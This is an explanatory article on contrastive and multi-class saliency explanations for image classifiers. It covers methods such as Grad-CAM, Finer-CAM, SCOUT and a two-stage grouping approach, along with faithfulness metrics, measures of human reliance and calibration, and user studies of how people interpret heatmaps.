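# How people interpret AI explanations shown for several candidate classes

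## What an explanation of one class leaves out

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one class from a fixed list, such as "screwdriver", "syringe" or "beagle". Most modern classifiers are neural networks with millions of internal numbers, and nobody can read the reasons for a decision directly from those numbers. Researchers in explainable AI therefore build methods that estimate which parts of the picture influenced the result. Users usually see such an explanation only for the class the network chose, even when another class came close.

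The choice starts as a list of scores. The network computes one score, or logit, for every class it knows, and a function named softmax converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. For a class A with score $z_A$,

$$p_A = \frac{e^{z_A}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}$$

where the sum runs over all the classes. Every class on the list is a candidate class for the picture. The one with the highest score is the predicted class, and it becomes a recommendation when an interface shows it to the user as advice. The class with the second-highest score is the runner-up. Because all classes share the same denominator, the ratio between two probabilities depends only on the gap between the two scores: $p_A/p_B = e^{z_A - z_B}$.

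An attribution explains a model's score for one class by giving each part of the input a number for how much it counted for or against that class. For an image, a saliency map shows these numbers as a heatmap over the picture. *Two-Stage Holistic and Contrastive Explanation of Image Classification* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2023) points out that methods usually compute the map from the logit or probability of a single class. Someone therefore has to choose a class before the map can be computed. A single-class display explains only the predicted class, while a multi-class display explains two or more candidate classes for the same case.

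### The screwdriver and the syringe

Xie and colleagues ran GoogleNet, an image classifier from 2015, on a photograph of a screwdriver. The network gave screwdriver a probability of 0.49, syringe 0.38, and all other classes a combined 0.13. It was right, but only narrowly, since by the formula above the scores for screwdriver and syringe differed by only about 0.25.

A user who sees only the screwdriver heatmap gets one label and one highlighted region, which together make the prediction look confident and well justified. With the syringe heatmap added, the user can see that the network had trouble telling the two tools apart. The user can also see that the two maps are almost identical, so neither shows why the network chose one label over the other. Xie and colleagues say that without the labels, it would be virtually impossible to match each map to the right tool.

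The second heatmap shows where the evidence for syringe lies. Printing "0.49 screwdriver, 0.38 syringe" under the photograph would also reveal a close call, and in less room, but it would leave out that location. Heatmaps for several classes can also help show whether two labels refer to the same object, which a list of probabilities can't. Another photograph from the same paper contains a cello and a guitar. Xie and colleagues gave it to a different network, ResNet50, whose top classes were cello (0.839), acoustic guitar (0.081), banjo (0.036), violin (0.021) and electric guitar (0.008). Acoustic guitar ranks second, but it refers to a different object in the picture, so it isn't an alternative label for the cello. The main alternative is violin, in fourth place.

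Xie and colleagues also show a photograph that GoogleNet misclassified. The object is again a screwdriver, but the network scored syringe at 0.50 and screwdriver at 0.38. A single-class display would explain only syringe, so the user would have no sign that the correct answer ranked second.

### Why A, why B, and why A rather than B

A user looking at the screwdriver photograph might ask why the network predicted screwdriver, what in the image suggested a syringe, or why screwdriver scored higher than syringe. A single-class display addresses only the first question, and a multi-class display addresses the first two. Neither directly answers the third, which calls for a contrastive explanation of why one class scored higher than another.

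A user with both heatmaps might try to work out the contrast by comparing them. An example with invented numbers shows what this requires. Suppose that only two parts of the picture matter, and that the attributions for each class add up to its score.

| Part of the picture | Counts for screwdriver | Counts for syringe | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shaft | 3.00 | 3.40 | −0.40 |
| Handle | 1.20 | 0.55 | +0.65 |
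| Total score | 4.20 | 3.95 | +0.25 |

The shaft favours syringe over screwdriver, and the handle is the reason the model answers screwdriver. But the screwdriver heatmap would be brightest on the shaft, so a user would reasonably take the shaft as the main reason for the answer. The syringe heatmap would be brightest there too. To find the real reason, the user would have to subtract one map from the other by eye, which works only if the maps share a colour scale and differ enough to notice. *CASE* (Williamson, Ji and Dwyer, 2025) found that many widely used methods produce nearly the same map whatever the class, so the difference is often too small to notice.

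Real networks behave similarly. In *Contrastive Concept Importance*, Visser, Roberts and Hammer (2026) extracted ten visual concepts that a network uses for beagles, which it often confuses with English foxhounds. They then measured how much each concept contributed to the gap between the beagle and foxhound scores. One concept that ranked high for beagles in general mattered much less for telling the breeds apart, and another favoured foxhound. A user who saw only the general ranking for beagles could have read every important concept as evidence for beagle.

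There is also evidence that explaining a class's score can differ from explaining the network's decision. *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"* (Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge, 2025) repeated an experiment on nine networks in which an image's pixels were changed slightly in the direction an explanation indicated. Following the ordinary explanation of one class raised that class's logit, while following an explanation that subtracted the strongest rival raised the class's probability and the network's accuracy. This makes sense, because a higher score for screwdriver does little to change the decision if the score for syringe rises too.

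How much users want the contrast is less certain than the literature tends to suggest. The usual authority is Miller's *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), which surveyed more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science. Miller concluded that people ask why one event happened instead of another (the "foil"). That work concerns how people explain things to each other, so applying it to heatmaps is an extrapolation, though a plausible one. *Questioning the AI* (Liao, Gruen and Miller, 2020) matched explanation methods to questions users might ask, to prepare for interviews with 20 design practitioners at IBM. It listed saliency maps only under "why" and assigned "why not" to other methods.

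If a display doesn't state which classes it compares, the user has to guess, and may mistake the answer to one question for the answer to another. In *Rethinking Saliency Maps*, Elisha, Cohen and colleagues (2026) give the example of a map that highlights fur texture. Fur may well separate a husky from a shih-tzu, but it doesn't help explain why the animal is a dog and not a cat. Elisha and colleagues argue this point but don't test it on users.

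Contrastive explanations also differ from counterfactual ones, although *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) notes that people often conflate the two. A counterfactual explanation looks for a small change to the input, such as a thicker handle in the picture, that would have led to a different result. A contrastive explanation explains the difference between two outcomes without changing the input.

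### Measuring reliance and confidence

To find out whether a fuller display helps, researchers mostly start by counting two kinds of mistake in people's answers. Over-reliance means agreeing with the model when it is wrong, and under-reliance means disagreeing with it when it is right. Suppose a model is wrong on 10 cases and right on 30. A user who agrees with it on 6 of the 10 wrong cases has an over-reliance of 60%. If the same user disagrees with it on 3 of the 30 right cases, their under-reliance is 10%.

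People can follow a model equally often and still differ in how accurate their final decisions are, so *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) treats the accuracy that goes with a given level of reliance as a range. For example, suppose a model gets two of three yes-or-no cases right, and a user follows it twice and overrides it once. All three final answers are correct if the user overrides the model's mistake, but only one is correct if the user overrides one of its right answers.

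Even the definition of over-reliance varies from study to study. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies and found that about half used the plain definition above, which counts users as over-relying even if they would have given the same wrong answer without help. Most of the others asked users for an answer before showing the advice and looked only at cases where the two differed, which comes closer to measuring the influence of the advice.

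Having more than two classes also complicates measuring over-reliance, because people can reject the model's wrong answer and still be wrong. In *Towards the New XAI*, Le, Miller and colleagues (2024) asked people to judge whether houses had a low, medium or high price. They define over-reliance in words as making the same decision as the model when the model was wrong, but their formula counts any wrong answer on such a case. If the model predicts "low" for a house that belongs in "high", someone who picks "medium" has over-relied according to the formula but not according to the words. Some participants never saw the model's prediction, so for them the measure can only mean agreement with a prediction they hadn't seen.

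Users can also over-rely on a model without any lapse of judgement. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time, a user working alone is right 60% of the time, and nothing on the screen helps to tell good advice from bad. The user should then always follow the model, which results in 100% over-reliance. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) instead compares how much people rely on the model with how much a rational user would. By that standard, the user in the example does nothing wrong, and the display is at fault because it gives no warning of errors.

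Confidence needs its own measures, such as calibration, which is how closely stated confidence matches the share of answers that are correct. A person who claims to be 80% sure on 20 questions is well calibrated if 16 answers are right, and overconfident by 20 percentage points if only 12 are.

The Brier score is the mean squared gap between stated probabilities and outcomes, where an outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better. Someone who is 80% sure of each of two answers and gets one right scores $(0.2^2 + 0.8^2)/2 = 0.34$. Le and colleagues apply it to the probability a person gives to the chosen answer.

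The Brier score depends on knowing which answers are right as well as on calibration. A user who copied GoogleNet's probabilities for the two screwdriver photographs would be about 50% sure each time and right once. The user would be almost perfectly calibrated, as far as two cases can show, but would still get a mediocre Brier score of 0.255. For comparison, a person who picks at random among three options and honestly reports one-third confidence can expect a score of about 0.22. Someone who knows more than a guesser can still score worse by being too sure.

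### Understanding the model and deciding well

Helping people understand a model and helping them make good decisions are different goals. Researchers usually test understanding by forward simulation, in which people look at an explanation and predict the model's answer. The matching task, in which people pair unlabelled explanations with class names, is closely related. In a decision task, people give their own answer and the researcher compares it with the truth. For the misclassified photograph, "syringe" is the correct response in forward simulation, because GoogleNet chose it, but an error in a decision task.

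Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, regard forward simulation, in which people predict the model's output, as a minimal requirement. An explanation that can't help people do this under controlled conditions is unlikely to improve their decisions, though one that can may still not improve them. Even this requirement can be hard to meet. They showed people artificial curves with heatmaps marking the region that determined the class, and those who saw fully correct heatmaps predicted the answer 69% of the time, compared with 50% expected from guessing.

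*Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI Systems* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) shows most clearly that the two tests, predicting an AI's answer and making a decision with its help, can give different results. Participants saw photographs of meals, and a simulated AI judged whether fat made up more than a certain share of the nutrients. The AI was correct 75% of the time and explained its answers with either four similar meals or a list of the ingredients it had recognised. When 183 people had to predict the AI's answer, they were right 64% of the time with either kind of explanation. In a separate experiment, people judged the meals themselves, 65 of them with both the AI's recommendations and its explanations. When the AI was wrong, these 65 answered correctly 63% of the time with the similar meals and 48% with the ingredient lists, yet they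 trusted the AI more when it listed ingredients.

Buçinca and colleagues think the reason is effort. People have to study the explanation to predict the AI's answer, but when making a decision they can skip it and accept the recommendation. The researchers didn't measure this directly, and their explanations covered a yes-or-no question, not several candidate classes. Still, the concern is stronger for multi-class displays, because four heatmaps give people more to skip than one. A good score on a matching task is therefore weak evidence that the same display will improve people's decisions.

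## How explanations for several classes are computed, and why they often look alike

The simplest way to explain several candidate classes is to take a method built for one class and run it once for each. Grad-CAM, a popular method for image classifiers, shows what changes between the runs. The network first turns the picture into a stack of feature maps, which are coarse grids that record where a visual pattern such as blue plumage appears. Grad-CAM then measures how strongly the score for class $c$ responds to each feature map $A_k$, uses the answer as a weight $w_k^c$, and adds up the weighted maps:

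$$L^c = \text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k w_k^c A_k\Big)$$

ReLU replaces negative values with zero, so the heatmap shows only evidence for the class. The feature maps are the same in every run, and only the weights differ.

Zhang, Gu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Finer-CAM* that when Grad-CAM is applied to the network's last layer before the scores, its weights for a class are proportional to the ones the network uses to compute that class's score. Two classes with similar weights therefore get similar heatmaps. They found that most pairs of classes have quite different weights, but some have very similar ones. The blue grosbeak and the grandala, for instance, are both blue birds that differ mainly in wing colour. On a photograph of a grosbeak, the heatmaps for the two species are nearly identical and cover mostly the body. Neither map is wrong, because the blue body raises both scores.

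Classes that look nothing alike can also get the same map. *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation* (2018) tested layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes a class's score backwards through the network and divides it among the pixels. On a photograph of a zebra and an elephant, the two classes' maps were the same, and each highlighted both animals. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) shows a photograph of a Siberian husky for which the map of evidence for "Siberian husky" looks essentially the same as the map for "transverse flute".

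Rudin attributes the similarity to saliency maps' tendency to highlight edges, which are in the same place whatever the class. She also objects to demonstrating a method only on the correct class. Even if the method produced identical maps for every class and the model were always wrong, that one map would make both look good. This argument rests on an example, but it suggests an easy check, which is to generate a map for an absurd class and see whether it differs from the map for the correct one.

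If the maps for two classes look nearly identical, the classes may share the same evidence, or the method may hardly respond to the choice of class, and a user can't tell which from the maps alone.

### When a higher score means a lower probability

Even a map that does respond to the class can mislead if it explains the raw score. Adding the same amount $t$ to every class's score leaves all the probabilities unchanged, because the extra factor cancels:

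$$\frac{e^{z_A+t}}{\sum_k e^{z_k+t}} = \frac{e^t\,e^{z_A}}{e^t\sum_k e^{z_k}} = p_A$$

A score is meaningful only in comparison with the other scores. Suppose three classes all start at a score of 0, and one feature of the input then adds a different amount to each.

| Class | Feature adds | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| B | +3 | 0.33 | 0.84 |
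| C | 0 | 0.33 | 0.04 |

Suppose a feature adds +1 to class A's score, +3 to class B's and 0 to a third class's. The feature cuts A's probability by about two thirds because it raises B's score much more, but a user shown the explanation of A's score would naturally read the +1 as evidence for A. In a second model, the same feature adds −1, +1 and −2. Each number is 2 lower, so the probabilities are exactly the same, but the attribution for A is now negative.

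Whether the feature raises A's probability also depends on how likely the other classes were to begin with. If A starts at 30%, B at 1% and C at 69%, the original feature raises A to 48%, because B starts too low for its larger gain to pull A down.

In *Axiomatic Interpretability for Multiclass Additive Models*, Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2018) studied this problem in generalized additive models, which people usually consider easy to read. These models have one curve per class for each feature, showing how much the feature adds to that class's score. The researchers drew six sets of curves for a model with three classes and one feature. All six sets make identical predictions, even though the curves all rise in one set, all fall in another and oscillate in a third. In one set, the curves for classes A and B both rise, although only A's probability rises.

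The problem arises because adding the same amount to every class's curve at a given feature value doesn't change the predictions. Zhang, Tan and colleagues use this freedom to fix the problem. They choose the amounts so that each class's curve rises where its average probability rises and falls where it falls. If several choices would work, they take the one that gives the smoothest curves. They prove that a suitable choice always exists.

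They tried it on records of almost four million births in the United States in 2011, with 12 possible outcomes: survival, ten leading causes of death, and all other causes. Plots of such models usually measure every class against a "normal" one, here survival. Plotted that way, all 11 curves for death fell as birthweight rose to 3,000 grams, and a medical expert asked why the risk didn't differ more by cause. In the corrected curves, the risk of death from congenital malformations peaked at about 1,500 grams, and the risk of death from accidents was lower for the smallest babies. The original plot contrasted each cause of death with survival, and it misled the expert because it looked like a plot of the risks themselves.

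The same problem arises in deep networks. Many saliency methods use gradients, which measure how much a score changes when each pixel changes slightly. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, show that adding the same function of the picture to every class's score can change each class's gradient map arbitrarily without changing any prediction. *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023) describes two models that behave identically around a given input. Their maps can differ greatly when computed from the raw scores, but are the same when computed from the probabilities.

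These are proofs of what could happen, but the gradient maps of ordinary trained networks usually look sensible. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that this is because a network implicitly learns what pictures of each class tend to look like, and the gradients of its scores reflect that knowledge. In their experiments, the maps became more structured and informative when training brought this implicit knowledge closer to the real data, and less so when training moved it further away. If they are right, the map for "beagle" mostly shows what makes a picture look like a beagle, which can differ from why the network preferred beagle to foxhound.

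### With two classes, the second explanation can be redundant

Explaining probabilities instead of scores removes the problem of the shared amount, but it has an odd consequence when a model has only two classes. Since $p_B = 1 - p_A$, a feature that raises the probability of A by 0.2 must lower that of B by 0.2. If $\phi_i^A$ is the signed attribution of feature $i$ for the probability of A, then

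$$\phi_i^B = -\phi_i^A$$

When there are only two classes, the explanation for one is the explanation for the other with its signs reversed. This holds for gradients and for methods that compare the probability with and without a feature. Zhang, Tan and colleagues illustrate the symmetry with a model of death from pneumonia, where the curve for surviving at each age is the mirror image of the curve for dying. The second explanation adds no information, so if people decide differently after seeing both, the cause must be the presentation. For example, the second chart might draw their attention to an answer they would otherwise have ignored.

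The rule can fail when a network has two outputs, because it computes two raw scores whose maps need not mirror each other. *Why Not Other Classes?* (Wang and Wang, 2022) shows that only the difference between the scores matters to the classification in this case, so neither score is enough to explain it. Another exception is a display that hides negative values. It omits the evidence against A, which a second map for B then shows.

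With three or more classes, the attributions for all the probabilities still add up to zero, but no single map determines the others. How much a second map adds depends on how many classes have a substantial probability. Eriksson and colleagues randomly selected bird photographs from those where the runner-up had a probability above 10%. Ordinary maps for the top two classes looked much alike, differing mostly in intensity, while contrastive maps were almost complementary. So when two classes have nearly all the probability, ordinary maps may fail to show the difference between them, and contrastive maps may show the same difference twice, in which case one map in two colours would be enough.

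### Subtracting the rivals

The most direct contrastive method subtracts the map of a rival from the map of the class of interest. Someone has to decide which rival, or which mixture of rivals, to subtract. Wang and Wang compare three options. Mean contrast subtracts the average over all other classes, and max contrast subtracts only the strongest one. Their own proposal, weighted contrast, subtracts every other class in proportion to its probability:

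$$\phi^A_{\text{weighted}} = \phi^A - \sum_{s \neq A} \alpha_s\,\phi^s, \qquad \alpha_s = \frac{p_s}{1-p_A}$$

The weights $\alpha_s$ add up to 1, so any amount that all the classes share cancels out. In the three-class example, the feature's attribution for A becomes $1 - (3+0)/2 = -0.5$, which has the right sign.

Weighted contrast is also easy to compute. Differentiating the softmax formula gives

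$$\nabla p_A = p_A(1-p_A)\Big(\nabla z_A - \sum_{s\neq A}\alpha_s \nabla z_s\Big)$$

The part in brackets is the weighted contrast of the gradients, and the factor in front of it is the same for every pixel. Applying an ordinary gradient method to the probability instead of the score is therefore enough to produce a contrastive map. Mean contrast is less useful. When Eriksson and colleagues tried it on 200 bird species, its maps were almost the same as the ordinary ones, because an average over so many classes gives very little weight to the one competing class that matters.

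In an example from Wang and Wang, a network mistook a black-footed albatross for a northern fulmar, giving fulmar a probability of 0.73 and albatross 0.22. They blurred the pixels that each map marked as evidence against albatross, which should have made albatross more likely. The probability of albatross fell below 0.05 when they used the ordinary map and rose to 0.84 when they used the contrastive map.

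Eriksson and colleagues repeated this kind of test over many bird photographs. They kept only the pixels that counted for a class, or only those that counted against it, and blurred the rest. Then they measured how the top two classes split the probability between them. These are their results with Grad-CAM:

| Pixels kept | Class's share at the start | Share with ordinary map | Share with weighted contrast |
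|---|---|---|---|
| For the top class | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| Against the top class | 0.71 | 0.43 | 0.27 |
| For the runner-up | 0.29 | 0.46 | 0.76 |
| Against the runner-up | 0.29 | 0.40 | 0.20 |

The most telling result is in the last row, where keeping only the pixels that the ordinary map marked as evidence against the runner-up increased the runner-up's share. The test favours weighted contrast because it measures the balance between classes, which is what that method explains. But a user who wants to know why the runner-up lost cares about the same balance.

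Finer-CAM, the method of Zhang, Gu and colleagues, subtracts at an earlier stage. It takes the difference between the two classes' weights and only then builds the map:

$$w_k^{A,B} = w_k^A - \gamma\, w_k^B$$

The number $\gamma$ controls the strength of the comparison. At 0 the result is ordinary Grad-CAM, and higher values narrow the map to finer details. The order of the steps matters because of ReLU. Suppose a spot in the picture counts −1 for A and −4 for B. It favours A by 3, but ReLU sets both values to zero in the finished maps, so subtracting one map from the other misses this difference. Zhang, Gu and colleagues found that subtracting finished maps also gave noisy results.

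The choice of comparison class changes the explanation considerably. For one bird with a yellow neck and chest, Grad-CAM highlighted the yellow areas, which similar species also have. Finer-CAM highlighted the wing, the head or the back, depending on which of three similar species it used for comparison.

Finer-CAM's measured gains over Grad-CAM are modest. Zhang, Gu and colleagues masked the 5% of pixels that each map ranked highest and measured how much more the class's probability fell than its closest rival's. On a dataset of 525 bird species, the difference was 0.174 for Grad-CAM and 0.192 for Finer-CAM with three rivals averaged. Finer-CAM scored 0.198 when it used only the runner-up, which is expected because the measure also uses the closest rival. It scored 0.174 when it used only the fourth-place class, the same as Grad-CAM.

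### Multiplying by an inverse map

Wang and Vasconcelos (2020), in *SCOUT*, multiply maps instead of subtracting them. To explain why a picture shows A and not B, they start with the map for A and invert the map for B by subtracting each value from the map's maximum. The product is high where A has a lot of evidence and B has little. They argue that these two maps alone are too blurry for similar classes, because each usually covers much of the object, so they add a third map that shows where the network finds the classification easy:

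$$d = a^A \times (\max a^B - a^B) \times a^{\text{confidence}}$$

The display can also include a photograph of the rival class with its own map. A user might then see the white throat of a Laysan albatross next to the black throat of a sooty albatross.

Multiplication has a weakness that shows up in the invented screwdriver example from earlier. The shaft counted 3.00 for screwdriver and 3.40 for syringe, and the handle counted 1.20 for screwdriver and 0.55 for syringe. The product column leaves out the confidence map.

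| Comparison | Part | Subtraction | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screwdriver over syringe | Shaft | −0.40 | 0 |
| Screwdriver over syringe | Handle | +0.65 | 3.42 |
| Syringe over screwdriver | Shaft | +0.40 | 0 |
| Syringe over screwdriver | Handle | −0.65 | 0.99 |

Subtraction again separates the handle from the shaft, but the product highlights the handle in both directions. The shaft is the highest point of both maps, so its inverted value is zero each time and stays zero when multiplied by a confidence map. Real maps have many more locations, but the product will still tend to suppress any place where both maps peak, and similar classes often peak in the same place.

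Wang and Vasconcelos tested their maps on bird photographs with 15 marked body parts. They counted a highlighted part as correct if it differs between the two species. With the VGG16 network, precision was 0.84 when the rival was a random species and 0.64 when it was the species a weaker network chose, usually a lookalike. An earlier method that searches exhaustively for matching features reached 0.76 and 0.56 and took about 50 seconds per image, while SCOUT processed 26 images per second. The test shows that the maps highlight parts that distinguish the species, but it can't show that the network used those parts, because the correct answers are based on differences between the birds, not on the model.

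The maps helped people learn. Students who at first couldn't tell two warbler species apart classified them with 95% accuracy after studying ten pairs of photographs with the distinguishing regions lit up. Accuracy was 77% with the whole image lit and 60% with random regions lit.

### Contrasting groups first, then classes

Subtraction and multiplication both work poorly when a picture contains several objects. In the photograph of a cello and a guitar described earlier, violin was the main alternative to cello but ranked only fourth. If a gradient method contrasts cello with the other four top classes combined, weighting each by its probability, acoustic guitar gets a weight of 55% and violin only 14%. The resulting map mostly shows where the cello is, and shows little of what distinguishes it from a violin.

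The two-stage method of Xie and colleagues deals with this by first sorting the top classes into groups that the network tends to confuse. To find the groups, they run the network on its training images and record the top labels for each image. They then treat each list of labels as a short document and apply a method for finding words that often occur together. Hare and wood rabbit are in one group because they look alike, and computer mouse and keyboard are in another because they often appear in the same picture. Screwdriver and syringe are also close together, although a dictionary-based hierarchy of concepts places them far apart.

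For a new picture, the method needs maps for whole groups as well as for single classes. It treats a group $G$ as one large class whose probability is the sum of its members' probabilities and whose score is

$$z_G = \log \sum_{c \in G} e^{z_c}$$

Any ordinary saliency method can then produce a map $H_G$. In the first stage, the method subtracts the map for all the other groups together:

$$\hat H_G = \text{ReLU}(H_G - H_{\text{other groups}})$$

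In the second stage, it contrasts each class $c$ with the rest of its own group, and keeps only the pixels that supported the group in the first stage:

$$\hat H_c = \text{supp}(\hat H_G) \times \text{ReLU}(H_c - H_{G \text{ without } c})$$

Here $\text{supp}$ is 1 where the group's map is positive and 0 elsewhere. If all the top classes belong to one group, as with the screwdriver and the syringe, the first stage has nothing to contrast and the method reduces to plain subtraction. On the real photograph, the method highlighted the handle for screwdriver and the shaft for syringe.

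For the musical instruments, the first stage separates cello and violin, which correspond to the right side of the picture, from acoustic guitar, electric guitar and banjo, which correspond to the left. The second stage highlights the bottom of the instrument's body for cello and the middle of the strings for violin. This makes sense because cellos have large bodies and the strings of the two instruments look similar around the middle.

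### How faithful the contrasts are

A map is faithful if it highlights what the model relies on. To test this for contrasts, Xie and colleagues delete pixels in the order the map ranks them and track a contrastive score, which is the probability of the class multiplied by one minus the probability of its rivals. If the map highlights the right pixels, deleting them lowers the probability of the class and raises that of its rivals, so the score falls quickly. One measure, CAUC, is the area under the curve of this score as pixels are deleted, so lower is better. The other, CDROP, is the total fall in the score, with a penalty for highlighting too many pixels, so higher is better.

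Both measures were applied to 10,000 photographs. The table gives the averages for ResNet50 with two underlying saliency methods, Grad-CAM and RISE. RISE covers random parts of the picture and records how the probability changes.

| Method | CAUC, Grad-CAM (×10⁻³) | CAUC, RISE (×10⁻³) | CDROP, Grad-CAM (×10⁻²) | CDROP, RISE (×10⁻²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One map per class | 7.54 | 5.18 | 6.84 | 8.19 |
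| Subtracting all rivals | 7.19 | 4.65 | 7.01 | 8.35 |
| Multiplying by an inverse map | 7.68 | 4.96 | 5.22 | 7.01 |
| Two-stage method | 5.78 | 4.08 | 8.21 | 8.97 |

The two-stage method did best throughout, and the top of the ranking was the same with GoogleNet. In a user study, people also matched the two-stage method's maps to the right labels more often. Most of the improvement seems to come from the grouping. With Grad-CAM, plain subtraction lowered CAUC by only 5% compared with one map per class, while the two-stage method lowered it by 23%.

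Multiplication did worse than subtraction on every measure, although one sentence in the paper reverses the two. As Xie and colleagues describe it, their version of SCOUT multiplies two maps and has no confidence map, so the result may understate SCOUT's performance.

The design of the comparison also favours the two-stage method. The contrastive score compares a class with the others in its group, and the second stage contrasts those same classes. The other methods either ignore other classes or contrast a class with all of them.

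Elisha and colleagues criticise the measures themselves. CAUC covers only the pixels above a threshold, which makes it unstable for maps that spread over much of the picture. They also object to multiplying the probabilities. Suppose deleting pixels lowers the probabilities of both cello and violin to 0.05. The contrastive score is then 0.0475, which looks excellent even though the deletion has destroyed the evidence for both instruments.

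Their alternative tracks the difference between the two probabilities as 10% to 90% of the pixels are removed. They also devised versions that contrast a class with its group, or one group with another. Scores were higher for contrasts between groups, such as cars and trucks, than for those between similar classes, and they conclude that fine distinctions are harder to explain. That is plausible, but the versions use different formulas, so their scores aren't on a common scale. Some of the same researchers had also developed Iterated Integrated Attributions, the method that ranked first on the new measures.

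### Reference images and isolated parts

Some newer methods change what a class is compared with. *DiffCAM* (2025) contrasts a picture with a set of real images instead of with another class's score. The set can be all the images of one rival class, to contrast the two classes, or other images of the same class, which lets a user ask what is unusual about a particular beagle.

Tomczyk, Collyer-Hoar and Williams (2026), in *Keeping Parts Honest*, test whether the evidence comes from the highlighted place. Many recent image classifiers are vision transformers, which mix information from all over the picture at every step. When such a network scores the region around a bird's head, that region's numbers also contain information about the wings. The researchers took existing classifiers that explain their answers part by part and replaced a part's pixels with a plain colour. The models still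 attributed 75–95% of the original evidence to that part. A contrast between two classes would have the same error, because it could attribute the difference to the head when the evidence for it came from the wings.

Their own classifier processes each part separately, and allows parts to interact only in pairs that have their own place in the explanation. The score of a class is then an exact sum of contributions from parts and pairs. To explain a prediction, it takes each contribution to the predicted class and subtracts the average contribution to the next three classes:

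$$r_t = z_A^{(t)} - \frac{1}{3}\sum_{c \in \text{next three}} z_c^{(t)}$$

These differences add up exactly to the predicted class's lead over the average of the three. When the researchers replaced a part with a plain colour, only 3% of its evidence remained. The contributions predicted the effect of removing a part with a rank correlation of 0.94, compared with at most 0.34 for the other models. The guarantee applies only to a classifier built in this way, so it doesn't help explain a network already in use.

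## Whether people can tell the explanations apart

Xie and colleagues tested whether people can see the contrast between heatmaps for two classes. Deleting pixels can't show this, although it can show whether the contrast reflects the network. Participants saw a photograph, two heatmaps and two class names, and were asked to drag each name to its heatmap. Each heatmap had to get a different name, so guessing would be right half the time.

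Sixty participants were postgraduates on a machine learning course who had already trained image networks, and another 60 were first-year undergraduates with no such experience. Each group was split at random into three, and each third worked with only one kind of map. Participants first practised on one pair of classes, such as cello and violin, and checked each guess against the answer. They then matched the maps for new photographs of the same pair, and repeated the procedure with a second pair.

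These are the shares of correct matches, with 95% confidence intervals:

| Maps | Machine learning students | First-year students |
|---|---|---|
| One ordinary map per class | 0.45 ± 0.05 | 0.40 ± 0.08 |
| Multiplied by an inverse map (SCOUT) | 0.57 ± 0.09 | 0.51 ± 0.10 |
| Two-stage method | 0.83 ± 0.09 | 0.75 ± 0.12 |

Participants clearly did better than guessing only with the two-stage maps. The intervals for SCOUT include 0.50 in both groups, and the results for ordinary maps are below 0.50. Those low results are odd, because maps with no useful information should lead to a score of about 0.50, and the practice round should have corrected anyone who consistently read them the wrong way round. This is possibly because many participants saw the same photographs. If a few pairs of ordinary maps happened to suggest the wrong match, most people would have made the same mistakes, and intervals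 based on differences between people would be too narrow.

Xie and colleagues selected the photographs deliberately rather than at random. They started from pairs of classes that ResNet50 often confuses and removed classes that are unfamiliar, ambiguous or known mainly to experts. Ten AI researchers then nominated pairs that interested them and voted for the final ten pairs, which included ambulance and police van, harvester and tractor, and basketball and volleyball. A photograph qualified if it belonged to one of the two classes in a pair and the network ranked both among its top predictions, whether or not it chose the right one.

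With pairs like these, people can use what they already know. In one example, the two-stage map for ambulance highlights a red cross and the map for police van doesn't. Anyone who has seen an ambulance can match those maps without learning anything new about the network. The instructions were to go by the maps and not by life experience, but participants could still use both. The same kind of map might be much harder to match for two similar warblers, because most people don't know what to look for.

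The scores also partly reflect how consistent the maps are from one photograph to the next, because the practice round let people learn rules such as "the bottom of the instrument means cello". Someone seeing a pair of classes for the first time, without feedback on their answers, would probably do worse.

The study also can't show whether sorting the classes into groups helps people. Xie and colleagues left out plain subtraction, partly because it gives the same maps as the two-stage method when all the top classes belong to one group. Much of the improvement over ordinary maps may therefore come from subtraction alone.

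People's results didn't entirely follow the computational measures. For the RISE maps used in the study, the SCOUT versions had a worse CDROP score than ordinary maps, yet people matched them more accurately. Kares, Speith and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?*, found a similar mismatch in a study of 166 people. Of three popular saliency methods, Grad-CAM best helped participants judge how well a classifier performs, but Guided Backpropagation had the best mathematical scores.

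### Other tests with two candidate classes

People can also confuse maps for things that look quite different. In *Disentangling Hallucinations*, Bilgiç, Caramiaux and colleagues (2026) studied models that score how well a picture fits a written description. These models represent each description as a list of numbers, and the lists for related things overlap. As a result, a map for "sheep" can highlight a dog or a horse in a picture with no sheep. To correct this, they remove the part that a description shares with related ones before computing the map.

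Two hundred people then viewed photographs containing at least two different objects, each shown with one heatmap. They chose which object the model was focusing on, or "none of them". They were right significantly more often when the map came from the corrected description, but the underlying saliency method mattered more. The reported test statistics imply that the choice among five methods explained about 15% of the variation in accuracy that the other factors left unexplained, and the correction about 7%.

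Struski, Rymarczyk and Tabor (2024), in *InfoDisent*, tested explanations made of prototypes, which are patches of training images that resemble parts of the new image. Participants saw an image with explanations for the model's top two classes and had to say which class the model had chosen. With 60 people per dataset, they were right 64.7% of the time for birds and 59.3% for everyday images, compared with 50% for guessing.

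Struski and colleagues also list results on birds from earlier studies of four other prototype methods. These range from 51.5%, which is indistinguishable from guessing, to 67.9%, which means people were still wrong about one time in three. The highest result is from *LucidPPN* (2024), which used only photographs that both of the models it compared had classified correctly. The studies had different participants and photographs, so they don't establish which method is best.

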